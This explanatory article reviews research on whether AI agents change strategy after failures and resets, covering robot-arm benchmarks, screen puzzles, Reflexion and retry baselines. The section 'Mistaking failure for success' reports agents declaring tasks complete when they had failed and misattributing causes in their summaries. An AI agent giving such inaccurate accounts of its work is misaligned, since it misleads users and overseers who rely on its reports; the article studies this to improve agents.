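# Do AI agents change course after a simulated catastrophe and a restart?

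## What survives when an agent is reset

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It issues a command or makes a move in a game, sees the result, and chooses again. Researchers often test agents in simulations, partly because a simulation can end in disaster without doing real harm and then start over. Researchers can then see whether an agent that failed badly, and has information about what happened, revises its strategy, adjusts it slightly, or fails in the same way again.

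In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) placed five agents around a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can catch anything again. Starting from a full lake, the five agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If each takes 15 tons instead, the first month leaves 25 tons, which grow to 50. In the second month the agents want 75 tons and take all 50, so the stock collapses. If a researcher then refills the lake, tells the agents what happened and restarts the game, do they still take 15 tons each?

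Piatti and colleagues did not study that last step. They ran each simulation with five random seeds as separate trials, so the agents did not remember collapses from earlier runs. Other studies of simulated catastrophes also usually lack a restart that the agents remember. A catastrophe here is an outcome that cannot be undone within the run and that either ends the run or destroys what the agent was supposed to protect. The controlled experiments on restarts mostly use ordinary failures, such as a misplaced cube or a lost puzzle.

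### The agent loop

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn input text into probabilities for the next piece of text. Training sets the weights, and in most experiments with agents they stay fixed afterwards. The rest of the agent is the software around the model, called the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model a prompt with the instructions, the available tools and the user's request. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a directory. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer. This fits the definition of agents in Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*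 as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

Codex's requests are stateless, so the harness resends the conversation history with each one. The agent's memory of its previous move consists of that text. The text must fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model can handle in one call. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

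An agent with fixed weights can still behave differently at step 50 than at step 1, because the text in its input has changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. The change in behaviour lasts only as long as the text that caused it stays in the input.

### What can cross a reset

A reset can apply to an agent's environment or to its memory, and one can be reset without the other. Anthropic describes an agent playing Pokémon whose context window fills up and starts afresh while the game carries on. The agent then reads its saved notes and continues. Experiments on failure usually return the environment to its starting state instead, and the researchers decide how much text to keep. In *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), an agent can rewind its environment to a point partway through an attempt and keep its experience from the abandoned branch. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*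 describes a system that stores a complete log of events outside the context window. The harness can retrieve parts of the log later, but the model may not have access to a recorded event when it makes a decision.

When the environment returns to its starting state, the agent may receive nothing from earlier attempts (a memory-free retry). At the other extreme, the agent may continue in the same session with its full transcript, including its actions, their results and its reasoning.

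Shorter records lie in between. In a method called Reflexion, the agent writes a reflection on why it failed and receives that text on its next attempt. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which uses games about shared resources, combines several kinds of record. The harness keeps a list of rules the agent has learned from experience and a summary of each finished trial. The agent also writes free-form notes, but if it fails to rewrite them properly, it starts the next trial without any.

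*From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026) distinguishes stored rules from reflections because a rule should also help on tasks the agent has not yet tried. Similar forms of external memory can be useful. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights went on to solve 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. However, the robot agents in *SEAR* (2026) passed a library of experience from task to task, and a wrong belief saved in the library carried over along with the useful skills.

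Finally, developers can change the model's weights. The method in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) includes training an adapter, a small set of additional weights. A lesson stored in weights takes up no room in the context window.

How much an agent keeps after a reset makes a measurable difference. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of a simulated robot arm and set them tasks with hidden obstacles. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 57 of 102 resettable task instances on its first attempt. The researchers then gave it two more attempts at each and varied what it kept.

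| What the agent kept | Solved by second attempt | Solved by third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 of 57 | 14 of 57 |
| Camera images and verdicts | 13 of 57 | 22 of 57 |
| Images, verdicts and the robot's status replies | 20 of 57 | 29 of 57 |
| Full history, including its own commands and reasoning | 24 of 57 | 36 of 57 |

The 14 successes with nothing retained may look odd, since an agent that receives nothing from its failures cannot learn from them. The explanation lies in how a model chooses. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, write each action $a$ as a random draw:

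$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \rho, C, h)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its fixed weights $\theta$, $x$ is the task, $\rho$ is the public rules, $C$ is any text carried over from before the reset, and $h$ is what has happened so far in the current attempt. In a memory-free retry, $C$ is always empty. If the starting state is also the same, the first action of the tenth attempt has the same distribution as the first action of the first attempt, because no term in the formula depends on the failures in between.

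The random draw of tokens can still come out differently after a restart, and one different early move may lead to a very different attempt. The amount of variation depends partly on a setting called temperature. Piatti and colleagues set it to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token every time. In principle, an agent with that setting would repeat itself if it restarted with no memory in an identical world.

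### Slips and traps

Trying the same strategy again may avoid a slip, which is a failure of execution. For example, a driver who misses a turning can go back to the start and follow the same route successfully. Trying again doesn't help with a trap, which is a failure that comes from the strategy itself. If the route crosses a closed bridge, the driver will reach the same barrier however carefully he or she drives.

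Xie and colleagues use this distinction for robots. In one of their tasks, a key turns in only one direction. Most agents begin with an ordinary clockwise turn, which stalls. A firmer clockwise turn also stalls, so the agent has to turn the key counterclockwise. The overfished lake is also a trap, because the agents that emptied it caught what they intended to catch.

An agent does not automatically know whether it has made a slip or entered a trap. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a puzzle called Bolt Unscrew, in which screws hold boards in place and each removed screw must go into a free hole. If the holes fill up before a board comes loose, the level can't be completed from that position. No warning appears, but later moves stop working. The researchers restored 24 such positions and let the model GPT-5.6 Sol play on. In two thirds of the runs, it attributed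 the rejected moves to execution errors, such as missed clicks, and tried other targets. Only 8 of the 24 runs recovered from the dead position. The model's explanation is a reasonable default in ordinary computer use, where a rejected action often does mean a missed click, but here the moves failed because the holes were full.

### Four results of a restart

In the fishery, a restarted group of agents might repeat its earlier decision, take 15 tons each, and run out of fish in the second month. It might reduce the catch slightly, to 12 tons each, in which case the stock falls from 100 tons to 80, then to 40, and runs out in the third month. It might find a strategy that works, such as limiting the total catch to half of whatever the lake contains. Or it might adopt a worse strategy, in which each agent, having learnt that the fish ran out, rushes to take 20 tons while some are left, and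 the stock runs out in the first month.

An overcautious strategy can also fail. In the fishery variant in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), each agent needs seven units of fish per round and permanently drops out once its savings can no longer cover a shortfall. A complete ban on fishing would save the fish, but the agents would run out of savings and drop out.

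An agent changes course when it replaces the decision that caused the failure, whether or not the replacement succeeds. This is sometimes hard to distinguish from a small adjustment. In a game about quantities, cutting from 15 tons to 12 only postpones the collapse, while cutting to 10 prevents it, even though both look like the same kind of change.

An agent can also vary its moves after a restart without changing course. Zhang and colleagues took 24 failed attempts at the puzzle Bolt Unscrew and restarted each from the same solvable board. They erased the record of the earlier attempt, kept it in full, or replaced it with a summary the agent had written. The first move differed between these conditions in 20 of the 24 cases, but 79% of the retries ended in the same dead end as the original attempt, and none completed the level. Agents with the full history returned to the old dead end at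 least as often as agents without it. In all 24 summaries, the agents blamed execution or missing observations, and none identified that the free holes had run out. The agents that kept the history or a summary restarted with a record of a loss that further moves could not repair. This makes the experiment closer to a catastrophe than most such experiments, although only a puzzle level was at stake.

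On a different level of the same game, a human player also began by filling the holes and got stuck. The player changed the opening on the second attempt and cleared the level on the third. GPT-6 Astra, which could write and run code, got stuck without removing any boards in each of its first five attempts and cleared the level on its eighth. This comparison includes only one human player.

An agent that has failed often needs to act differently to succeed, but doing so is often not enough. In the household text game AlfWorld, Bai and colleagues found that none of the 304 later attempts that exactly repeated the failed sequence of actions succeeded, while 137 of the 704 attempts that changed the sequence did (about 19%).

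### Measuring learning against another try

Suppose that an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. Its chance of at least one success within three attempts is therefore

$$1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$$

or about 66%. The success rate has more than doubled, and the agent has learnt nothing: its chance on a fourth attempt is still 30%. After this kind of resampling, as *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* puts it, an agent is "just as likely to repeat the mistake" when the task comes up again.

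On its own, rising success over several attempts is weak evidence of learning. Bai and colleagues found that the success rate of an agent with no memory of its failures rose from 36% to 50% over five attempts on HotPotQA, a question-answering test. To detect learning, researchers have to compare agents that keep something from earlier attempts with agents that keep nothing, over the same number of attempts.

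They also have to run that comparison rather than calculate it, because the formula holds for a single task with a fixed chance of success but not for an average over tasks with different chances. If an agent solves half of its tasks 60% of the time and the other half never, its average is again 30%, but three attempts raise it to only 47%. Real benchmarks show the same pattern. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that an agent without memory solved 54.8% of tasks per attempt on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and 65.4% within three attempts. If every task had the same odds, three attempts would have solved 91%. In *Hippo* (2026), eight attempts on WebArena raised average success from 64.3% to only 73.6%. Random slips are unlikely to explain tasks that an agent fails eight times, though some of those tasks may be beyond the model's abilities.

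The choice of baseline can decide whether an experiment appears to show learning. On the robot tasks that reset, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 45% of first attempts and, with its history retained, on 86% within three. If each attempt had an independent 45% chance of success, luck alone would produce 83% within three, which leaves almost nothing for learning to explain. But when Xie and colleagues ran the retries without memory, the success rate within three attempts was only 62%, so retaining the history added about 24 percentage points.

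Successive attempts within one context are not independent either. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tend to repeat a failed action that remains in the context, so keeping a record can also do harm.

### Severity, visibility and cause

Even a very vivid failure may not make an agent change course. "Vivid" can mean that an outcome is severe, that it is easy to notice, or that it reveals a lot about its cause, and an outcome can have some of these properties without the others. A smoke alarm in a burning house signals a severe event and is very hard to miss, but it doesn't show what started the fire.

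Lost boards in Bolt Unscrew were final but hard to notice. When Zhang and colleagues added one truthful sentence saying that the board required recovery, the number of runs that recovered rose from 8 to 23 of 24. Across this condition and a second that also named the restart button, 45 runs recovered, but 34 of them then created a new dead end, and none of the 45 completed the level.

Some failures in the robot experiments were obvious, such as a weighted card tipping off a shelf or an empty carton buckling under the boxes stacked on it. Agents still slid the card out by the same end in 10 of 11 retries, and the stack collapsed again in 15 of 17. When retrying, the agents typically changed the speed of approach or shifted positions slightly.

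Information about the cause had a much larger effect. Xie and colleagues took 15 failed first attempts by Opus 5.5 and started a fresh agent from each, in two rounds. When agents learnt only that the previous attempt had failed, they succeeded 43% of the time. Adding the measured size of the error raised this to 53%, and adding the hidden physical cause raised it to 93%. Explicit repair instructions brought no further gain, with success at 83%. Neither experiment varied the severity of the failure, so neither shows whether a worse outcome, described equally clearly, would have changed the agents' behaviour more.

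## Robot agents that fail, are reset and try again

In the robot experiments by Xie and colleagues, agents that fail try again from the same starting scene, with a record of what happened. The failures are ordinary, such as a card falling off a shelf or a cube ending up in the wrong place. The benchmark, LEAF (Learning From Failure), consists of 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm at a table. Each task contains at least one trap, so an agent that repeats a common-sense plan more carefully will usually fail again.

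### How the benchmark works

Most tasks have a single hidden cause of failure. In three, the software shifts every command by a fixed amount, so a grasp aimed at the right place misses. In ten, something goes wrong along the way, such as a neighbouring box falling off a tray, and the agent has to correct the problem. In four, the obvious grasp or movement can't work. Five use objects with misleading shapes, such as a phone whose clear end caps make it longer than it looks, and twelve use objects with hidden physical properties, such as an off-centre weight. Six longer tasks each have three hidden causes of failure, one after another.

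Xie and colleagues made three instances of each task, 120 in all, and tested every instance with two scripted controllers. One had information about the hidden cause and completed the task, which shows that the instance is solvable. The other lacked that information and fell into the trap.

After each command, the agent receives two camera images and the measured position of the arm. It can move the gripper, look again, run its own scripts or declare that it has finished. It learns whether it has succeeded only when it declares that it has finished or runs out of its budget, and it isn't told why. After a failure, the simulator restores the same scene with the same hidden cause in all but six tasks. The agent continues in the same session with its full history, for up to three attempts. In the other six tasks, the scene stays as the agent left it, because a reset would undo the disturbance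 that the agent has to deal with. Agents hear about retries only after they have failed once, so they have no reason to treat the first attempt as a rehearsal.

The retries with and without history start from the same failed first attempts, so a luckier start cannot explain a difference between them.

Little is at stake in these tasks. In one, the agent pulls a board out from under a cube and may pull only once per attempt. A bad pull resembles a catastrophe only in that it can't be undone until the reset, and the only loss is a misplaced cube.

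### From a failed grasp to a new plan

One task asks the agent to pick up a thin red card from a wooden board and put it into a grey bin. The card lies flat and is too thin for the robot's fingers to grip, so the natural plan of pinching it from above doesn't work. In a run that Xie and colleagues illustrate, GPT-6 Astra failed on its first attempt, and the simulator put the card back. Astra, which still had the record of its failure, then slid the card partly over a free edge of the board, gripped the overhanging part and carried the card to the bin.

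The agent changed course by sliding the card to the edge, which replaced the decision that had caused the failure. A slower or firmer pinch would have been a small adjustment.

Astra needed no reset in 11 of the 12 instances where the obvious plan cannot work, because it solved them on its first attempt. Most of its successes across the benchmark included a mistake that it corrected during the attempt. The table gives percentages of all 120 instances.

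| Agent | Solved on first attempt | Part of these that included a repaired error | Solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 32.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 7.5% | 20.0% |

The difference between Astra and Opus 5.5 is not statistically significant. On first attempts, both succeeded between 67% and 100% of the time when the trap was a shifted command, a disturbance or an unworkable grasp, but they solved only 20% of instances with misleading shapes and 33% of those with hidden physical properties. Later attempts helped most on these two harder groups and on the chained tasks, where the agents reached between 53% and 86% within three attempts.

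### What the record of a failure adds

On the tasks that reset, keeping the history raised the share of instances solved within three attempts from 62% to 86% for Astra and from 58% to 79% for Opus 5.5. These percentages include instances that each agent solved on the first attempt, so they understate the effect of the history. Astra's rates correspond to 102 instances, of which it failed 56 on the first attempt. It later solved 42 of those 56 with its history and 17 without it.

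Having the history seldom hurt the agents' performance. Among tasks with a single cause, they solved 20% of instances only when they had the history and 1% only when they didn't.

But an agent can gain from its history without changing course, because the history also contains measurements. If the software shifts every command by the same distance, an agent that has measured the shift can correct for it on the next attempt and otherwise follow its old plan. Some of the gain probably comes from such corrections, which would fit the finding that Opus 5.5 recovered more often when it kept the robot's numerical status replies as well as the images.

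In the screen puzzle Bolt Unscrew, by contrast, none of the 126 retries that Zhang and colleagues ran across three models completed the level, with or without a record of the earlier attempt. One possible reason is that the records differed. A robot's log may contain a clue to the cause of the failure, such as an arm that stops two centimetres too high. The puzzle agents had a list of rejected moves, which they misread as missed clicks, and in 15 of their 24 written summaries they gave instructions to resume the failed attempt on the next try.

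The models differed too. The puzzle retries used GPT-5.6 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol also came last in LEAF. History helped stronger robot agents more. It added 24.5 percentage points for Astra and 21.6 for Opus 5.5, but 12.7 for Sonnet 5.5 and 10.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between models on a separate set of 22 simulated robot tasks. Agents could retry as often as the budget allowed, but within a single run and without a reset. After choosing a wrong approach to a step, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a wrong approach again on its next try in 76% of cases and succeeded in 2%. The figures were 48% and 22% for Astra, and 38% and 26% for Claude Fable 5.1.

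Even the better agents had more trouble fixing a wrong approach than an imprecise movement. After a movement that narrowly missed, Astra succeeded on the next try 33% of the time and Fable 37%. Agents repeated failed approaches even though the instructions told every agent to state what it thought had gone wrong before trying again.

Larger models may also be less likely to repeat a failed request immediately, though size is not the only factor. In a simulated household in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights repeated its request after 74.5% of failed actions, and one with 27 billion did so after 8.3%. But RoboBrain, a 32-billion-weight model built for robotics, repeated its request after 84.3% of failures in the text game AlfWorld.

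### Telling the agent why it failed

Xie and colleagues ran their feedback experiment, which varies how much fresh agents are told about an earlier failure, on Astra and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Opus 5.5. It covered eight tasks with misleading shapes or hidden physical properties. Opus failed 15 first attempts, Astra 14 and Sonnet 18. Each model retried only its own failures, twice at every level of feedback.

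Each level included the information from the previous one. The measured error might be an object's distance from its target. The hidden cause came without advice on what to do about it. The researchers had tested the final repair in the simulator.

| Information given to the agent | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure alone | 13 of 30 (43%) | 8 of 28 (29%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |
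| Measured error added | 16 of 30 (53%) | 14 of 28 (50%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Hidden cause added | 28 of 30 (93%) | 20 of 28 (71%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Tested repair added | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 28 (86%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |

Xie and colleagues stress the rises to 93% for Opus and 71% for Astra, but these are measured against agents that knew only that they had failed. Agents that knew the cause also knew the measured error, and knowing the error had already raised Astra's figure from 29% to 50%. Naming the cause therefore added about 21 points for Astra and 40 for Opus.

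Opus could carry out a repair once it knew what was wrong, so a lack of diagnosis explains nearly all of its failures here. Sonnet also often failed at repairs it had understood, because it held the object on its first grasp only 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus. Both models did slightly worse after they received a tested repair. Xie and colleagues suggest from the logs that the models may have followed it too rigidly, but the drop was only three runs for Opus and one for Sonnet, so it could also be chance. The sample is effectively smaller than it looks in the table, because each failure appears twice and Opus nearly always got the same result both times.

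In the task Clear Cover, the agent has to sort two red cubes and two blue cubes into boxes of matching colours, but a nearly invisible lid covers the blue box. On its first attempt, Opus 5.5 wrote a script that located the cubes by colour. Opus 5.5 released the blue cubes over the blue box and reported that the task was complete, although both cubes were lying on the lid.

A new agent then received the record of this attempt and learnt only that the attempt had failed. It calculated the position of the box more precisely. When it lowered a blue cube, the arm stopped at a height of 6.1 cm instead of the commanded 4.5 cm. The agent concluded that the cube had grazed the front wall, so it moved its target inwards and tried again, but the arm stopped at the same height. The agent then decided that the cube was resting on the floor of the box and used its remaining commands to make small sideways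 corrections.

Another fresh agent had the same record but also knew that a cube released over that box stops on a lid. It closed its empty gripper and lowered it slowly until it stopped at 6.1 cm. The agent then put the gripper just below the edge of the lid, pushed the lid off onto the table and placed both blue cubes in the box. Both agents had met the same resistance at the same height, but only the one that knew about the lid used the measurement to plan a different action.

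The cause of a failure is particularly hard to find when it occurs well before the failure becomes visible. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested agents that revise their own control policy between episodes. On a task about hanging up a tool, an agent that received feedback only on the whole episode kept attributing its failures to the final reach and modifying that part of the policy. It succeeded on just 7% of new cases. In a gear-assembly task, feedback on intermediate steps raised success from 10% to 70%. Agents packing syringes hardly needed feedback on intermediate steps. They reached 90% success with feedback on the whole episode, because the error is easy to see when a syringe lies across the opening of the container.

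### The same choice again

Xie and colleagues also directly examined whether agents changed the decision that had caused a failure, using four tasks with misleading shapes or hidden physical properties. When agents retried, they had their history and were told that they had failed, but not why.

Two of the four tasks are the ones with the weighted card and the empty carton. The card tips off the shelf if its heavier end comes out first. Agents repeated this mistake in 10 of 11 retries, and all 10 were by Astra or Opus 5.5. The carton is one of four similar-looking boxes. The collapse happened again in 15 of 17 retries, and those 15 came from four models. In the third task, Clear Cover, no agent removed the lid in 36 attempts. The fourth task requires a box long enough for the phone with the clear end caps. Counting first attempts as well as retries, Astra chose the right box in 4 of 8 attempts,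 Opus and Sonnet in 2 of 9 each, and DeepSeek in none of 9.

These failures are consistent with agents solving more than 80% of the benchmark within three attempts, because the four tasks involved make up only 12 of the 120 instances. An agent could fail all 12 on every attempt and still score 90% overall. The card result is especially narrow because it rests on at most 12 retries, with three instances, two models and two retries each. The high overall score comes largely from tasks where agents repaired the problem during the first attempt, or where the record of a failure gave them enough information to succeed later. Every task with a single cause that Opus never solved involved a misleading shape or a hidden physical property.

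The agents could physically carry out the right choice. When they learnt the cause in the feedback experiment, Astra and Opus succeeded in all 9 runs with the weighted card. Opus also succeeded in all 4 runs with the stack, all 6 with the phone and 3 of 4 with the lid.

The stack figure counts collapses, not unchanged plans, so some of the 15 repeated collapses could have followed a real change of order. If the carton is safe only at the top, an agent that shuffled the four boxes at random would still put it lower down three times in four. However, Xie and colleagues report that agents typically altered their speed or shifted positions slightly and left the supporting box or the leading end of the card as it was.

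Those adjustments make sense given what the agents believed. A card falling off a shelf is obvious, but the fall looks much the same whether the card is heavy at one end or the arm moved too fast. In 51% of the attempts in which Astra and Opus missed the cause, they blamed an error in the movement and changed the speed, force or distance. In another 33%, they treated the odd behaviour as a normal part of the scene. In both cases the agent noticed that something was wrong but misread it as a reason to keep the plan.

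An agent can even correctly describe how it keeps failing and still not succeed. In one case in *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026), which has no reset, an agent kept falling from a platform while trying to reach a woman on it. At round 81 it wrote "I keep dropping off the platform" and decided to climb back and approach more directly. It was still looking for a way to reach her at round 100.

### Mistaking failure for success

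An agent that believes it has succeeded has no reason to change anything. On the lid and phone tasks, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. Xie and colleagues report that in 69% of the false claims by Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd, such as an arm that stopped early, but explained it as normal. Agents looked at the scene after the final release in only 14% of cases.

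When the researchers told Opus to verify every condition of the goal, its success rate rose only from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause. More checking helped little because the lid was nearly invisible, so a second look revealed no more than the first. The agent would have had to suspect the surface and press on it.

Sharma and colleagues found that agents also made false claims on the broader set of tasks in RoboARCade, not only on those designed around deceptive objects. The agents wrongly claimed success on between 24% (Astra) and 39% (Claude Opus 5) of the steps they attempted.

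Agents also undid steps they had already completed. In the 13 LEAF tasks that record intermediate goals, this happened in 36% of attempts by Opus 5.5 and about half of those by Astra and Sonnet. For example, an agent might knock a block off its mark while closing a lid. The agents fully restored the lost work in at most a third of these attempts. They seldom rechecked a step once they had marked it complete in their plan.

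### Making a retry change something

Xie and colleagues used these observations to write LEAF-Lite, a short set of instructions that they added to the agent's prompt. The agent must test an assumption with a small, reversible movement before doing anything it can't undo. It must recheck all completed steps whenever it finishes another, and check the whole goal before it declares success. After a failed attempt, it must write a factual note and change at least one decisive physical choice named in that note, such as the object, the order or the direction of a push. A change to "speed, force or a small offset" does not count.

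With GPT-6.1 Sol as the model in both conditions, these instructions raised the success rate within three attempts from 75.0% to 90.0%. First-attempt success rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%, so most of the improvement came after a failure. The agent recovered from 45 of 57 failed first attempts with the instructions, compared with 33 of 63 without them. It also used about 30% fewer tokens with the instructions.

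The rule about changing a named choice can affect only retries, so the timing of the improvement suggests that the rule helped. But the instructions to probe and recheck also apply to retries, and Xie and colleagues did not report testing each change separately. A comparison with another harness offers some further support. RPent, which already required every retry to change a named choice, reached 84.2%, while SenseNova-RoboRSI, which used the same model but only kept the full conversation, reached 75.8%. These harnesses also differ in other ways. Xie and colleagues tested their rules on the same 40 tasks whose failures they had used to write them, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Outside a benchmark full of traps, the rule could even do harm, because it would make an agent abandon a sound plan after a mere slip.

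Training a model's weights on failures worked worse than these written rules. Xie and colleagues trained two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. One model, π0.5, solved 7 of 31 new instances within three attempts when it was trained only on successful attempts, but 2 when the training data also included failed attempts labelled as failures. The other, DM0.5-MEM, fell from 6 to 1. The length of training stayed the same, so the models trained on failures saw fewer successful examples, and the experiment does not establish why they did worse.

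Written instructions can also come from the agent itself. After Astra had failed a gamepad assembly task in all five trials, Sharma and colleagues had it read the records and write a strategy for fresh attempts. Agents that started with this text succeeded in three of five new trials. Astra then revised the text using the records of those trials, and agents that started with the revised version succeeded in all five of theirs.

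## Written self-criticism compared with simply trying again

The strategy that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the gamepad task is a form of written reflection, which older work also used. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method. The robot agents in LEAF usually kept their full history, but a Reflexion agent often keeps little more than a short text about its failure. If the agent wrote down the wrong cause, it has little else to correct the mistake with.

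Researchers have tested written self-criticism on ordinary failures, such as buying the wrong product in a simulated shop, but not on catastrophes. Most of the experiments restart the agent with a memory of its failure, and the most useful ones also run a retry without that memory for comparison.

### From a failure to a reflection

The agent attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. The evaluator may be a comparison with the correct answer, a set of unit tests (short programs that check code) or a simple rule, such as stopping an agent that has taken more than 30 actions. After a failure, a language model receives the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection. The harness stores this text and resets the environment. The agent starts again with the reflection in its context, and the cycle repeats until an attempt passes or the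 attempts run out. Shinn and colleagues kept at most three reflections at a time so that the prompt would fit in the context window.

In one task from AlfWorld, the household text game, the agent had to use a desk lamp to examine a mug. Both were on desk 1. The agent picked up the mug, went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On its next attempt it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded, but it again picked up the mug before using the lamp. The order of the search was therefore probably not the problem, and the useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location.

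### The original comparisons

On AlfWorld, Shinn and colleagues compared Reflexion with an agent that reset and tried again without writing anything. Over 12 trials, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 tasks and led the other agent by up to 22 percentage points. The other agent stopped improving between its sixth and seventh trials. Because both agents could retry, extra attempts alone do not explain the difference.

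Shinn and colleagues also had the agent retry questions from HotPotQA, a question-answering test, without reflections. It never solved a question that it had failed the first time. But in the later test by Bai and colleagues, an agent without memory solved some of the questions it had first failed.

In the best-known result, Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 wrote a single solution to each problem, while the Reflexion agent wrote its own tests, ran them and revised its code. To separate the effects of tests and reflections, Shinn and colleagues used 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. A single solution passed 60% of the time. Adding tests without reflections left the figure at 60%, adding reflections without tests lowered it to 52%, and using both raised it to 68%. This suggests that reflections can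 help when an agent also has test results to explain, though the eight-point gain is only four problems.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) later compared Reflexion and two other complex agents with simpler baselines on HumanEval. One baseline called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests supplied with the problem. Another did the same but raised the temperature slightly each time to make the attempts more varied. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best complex agent's, and Reflexion cost over 50% more to run. The paper left open whether reflection would help on harder programming tasks.

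Small models may not benefit at all. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, three attempts at each task. With reflections, it solved 12.1% of levels in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9.8% of MineSweeper boards and 3.5% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Without them, it did slightly better, at 12.5%, 10.9% and 4.5%. Shinn and colleagues had earlier stopped their own WebShop experiment after four trials because the agent wasn't improving.

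### Six attempts from the same starting failure

In VRL-Bench, Bai and colleagues built a stricter comparison. They tested three low-cost models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks such as logging in or booking a flight. Each agent had up to six attempts and stopped as soon as it succeeded. As in LEAF, all methods shared the same first attempt at each case. Each model was tested on 640 MiniWoB cases and 100 WebShop goals, for a total of 2,220 paired cases.

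In WebShop, the agent retries the same request after a reset. In MiniWoB, each retry presents a new instance of the same type of task, so the agent can reuse a strategy but has to read the new names and values.

| Model and benchmark | Solved without memory | Solved with Reflexion | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 87.3% | 88.9% | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) |
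| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 82.5% | 85.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 82.5% | 81.2% | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 45% | 51% | +6 (0 to +12) |
| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 39% | 55% | +16 (+8 to +25) |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 50% | 46% | −4 (−12 to +4) |

Only the WebShop result for GPT-5.4 nano has an interval that excludes zero. With reflections, that model solved 19 goals it had missed without memory, and missed three it had solved without memory. GLM-4.7-FlashX on WebShop gained six goals and lost ten, a difference that could easily be chance. In these results, Reflexion does not reliably improve on retrying, but the evidence that it does harm is weak.

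The evidence of harm is stronger for another kind of written memory. Bai and colleagues took two methods that normally carry lessons from task to task and restricted them to learning from failures within the current case. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model rewrites a single sheet of notes after each failure. This lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's success on WebShop by 11 points (interval −19 to −3). In ACE, a model only adds entries to its notes. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success on WebShop by 14 points (+7 to +22) but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's by five (the interval includes zero). The value of a written memory therefore depends on the model as well as the method.

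Agents that make the same number of attempts can also use different numbers of tokens. On WebShop, agents with Reflexion used about 2 to 3.6 times as many tokens per goal as agents without memory. Some of those extra tokens could have been used for more retries.

### Buying the same salt again

Bai and colleagues use two WebShop runs that share a failed first attempt to show how a reflection can mislead. One agent carried a short account of the failure into each new attempt and never met the request. The agent without memory tried a different product on its second attempt and succeeded. Bai and colleagues argue that an incomplete account of a failure can keep an agent on the wrong approach when it might have tried another after a fresh start.

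In one case, an agent using GPT-5.4 nano bought a kosher sea salt that only partly matched the customer's request, and scored 0.5. It then wrote its reflection, went back to the shop and bought the same salt, and did so on all five remaining attempts.

In another case, the customer wanted a foundation in the shade MN4. The agent first selected the right shade of an unsuitable product. It changed course once, on its second attempt, when it chose a different product but did not select the shade. When that failed, it went back to the original product, with the shade selected, for its last four attempts.

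Bai and colleagues chose the salt and foundation cases because they fitted a pattern, so these cases don't show how common the pattern is. In a pair they chose without regard to the outcome, the agent without memory failed all six times, while the agent with reflections succeeded on its third attempt.

### Invented explanations

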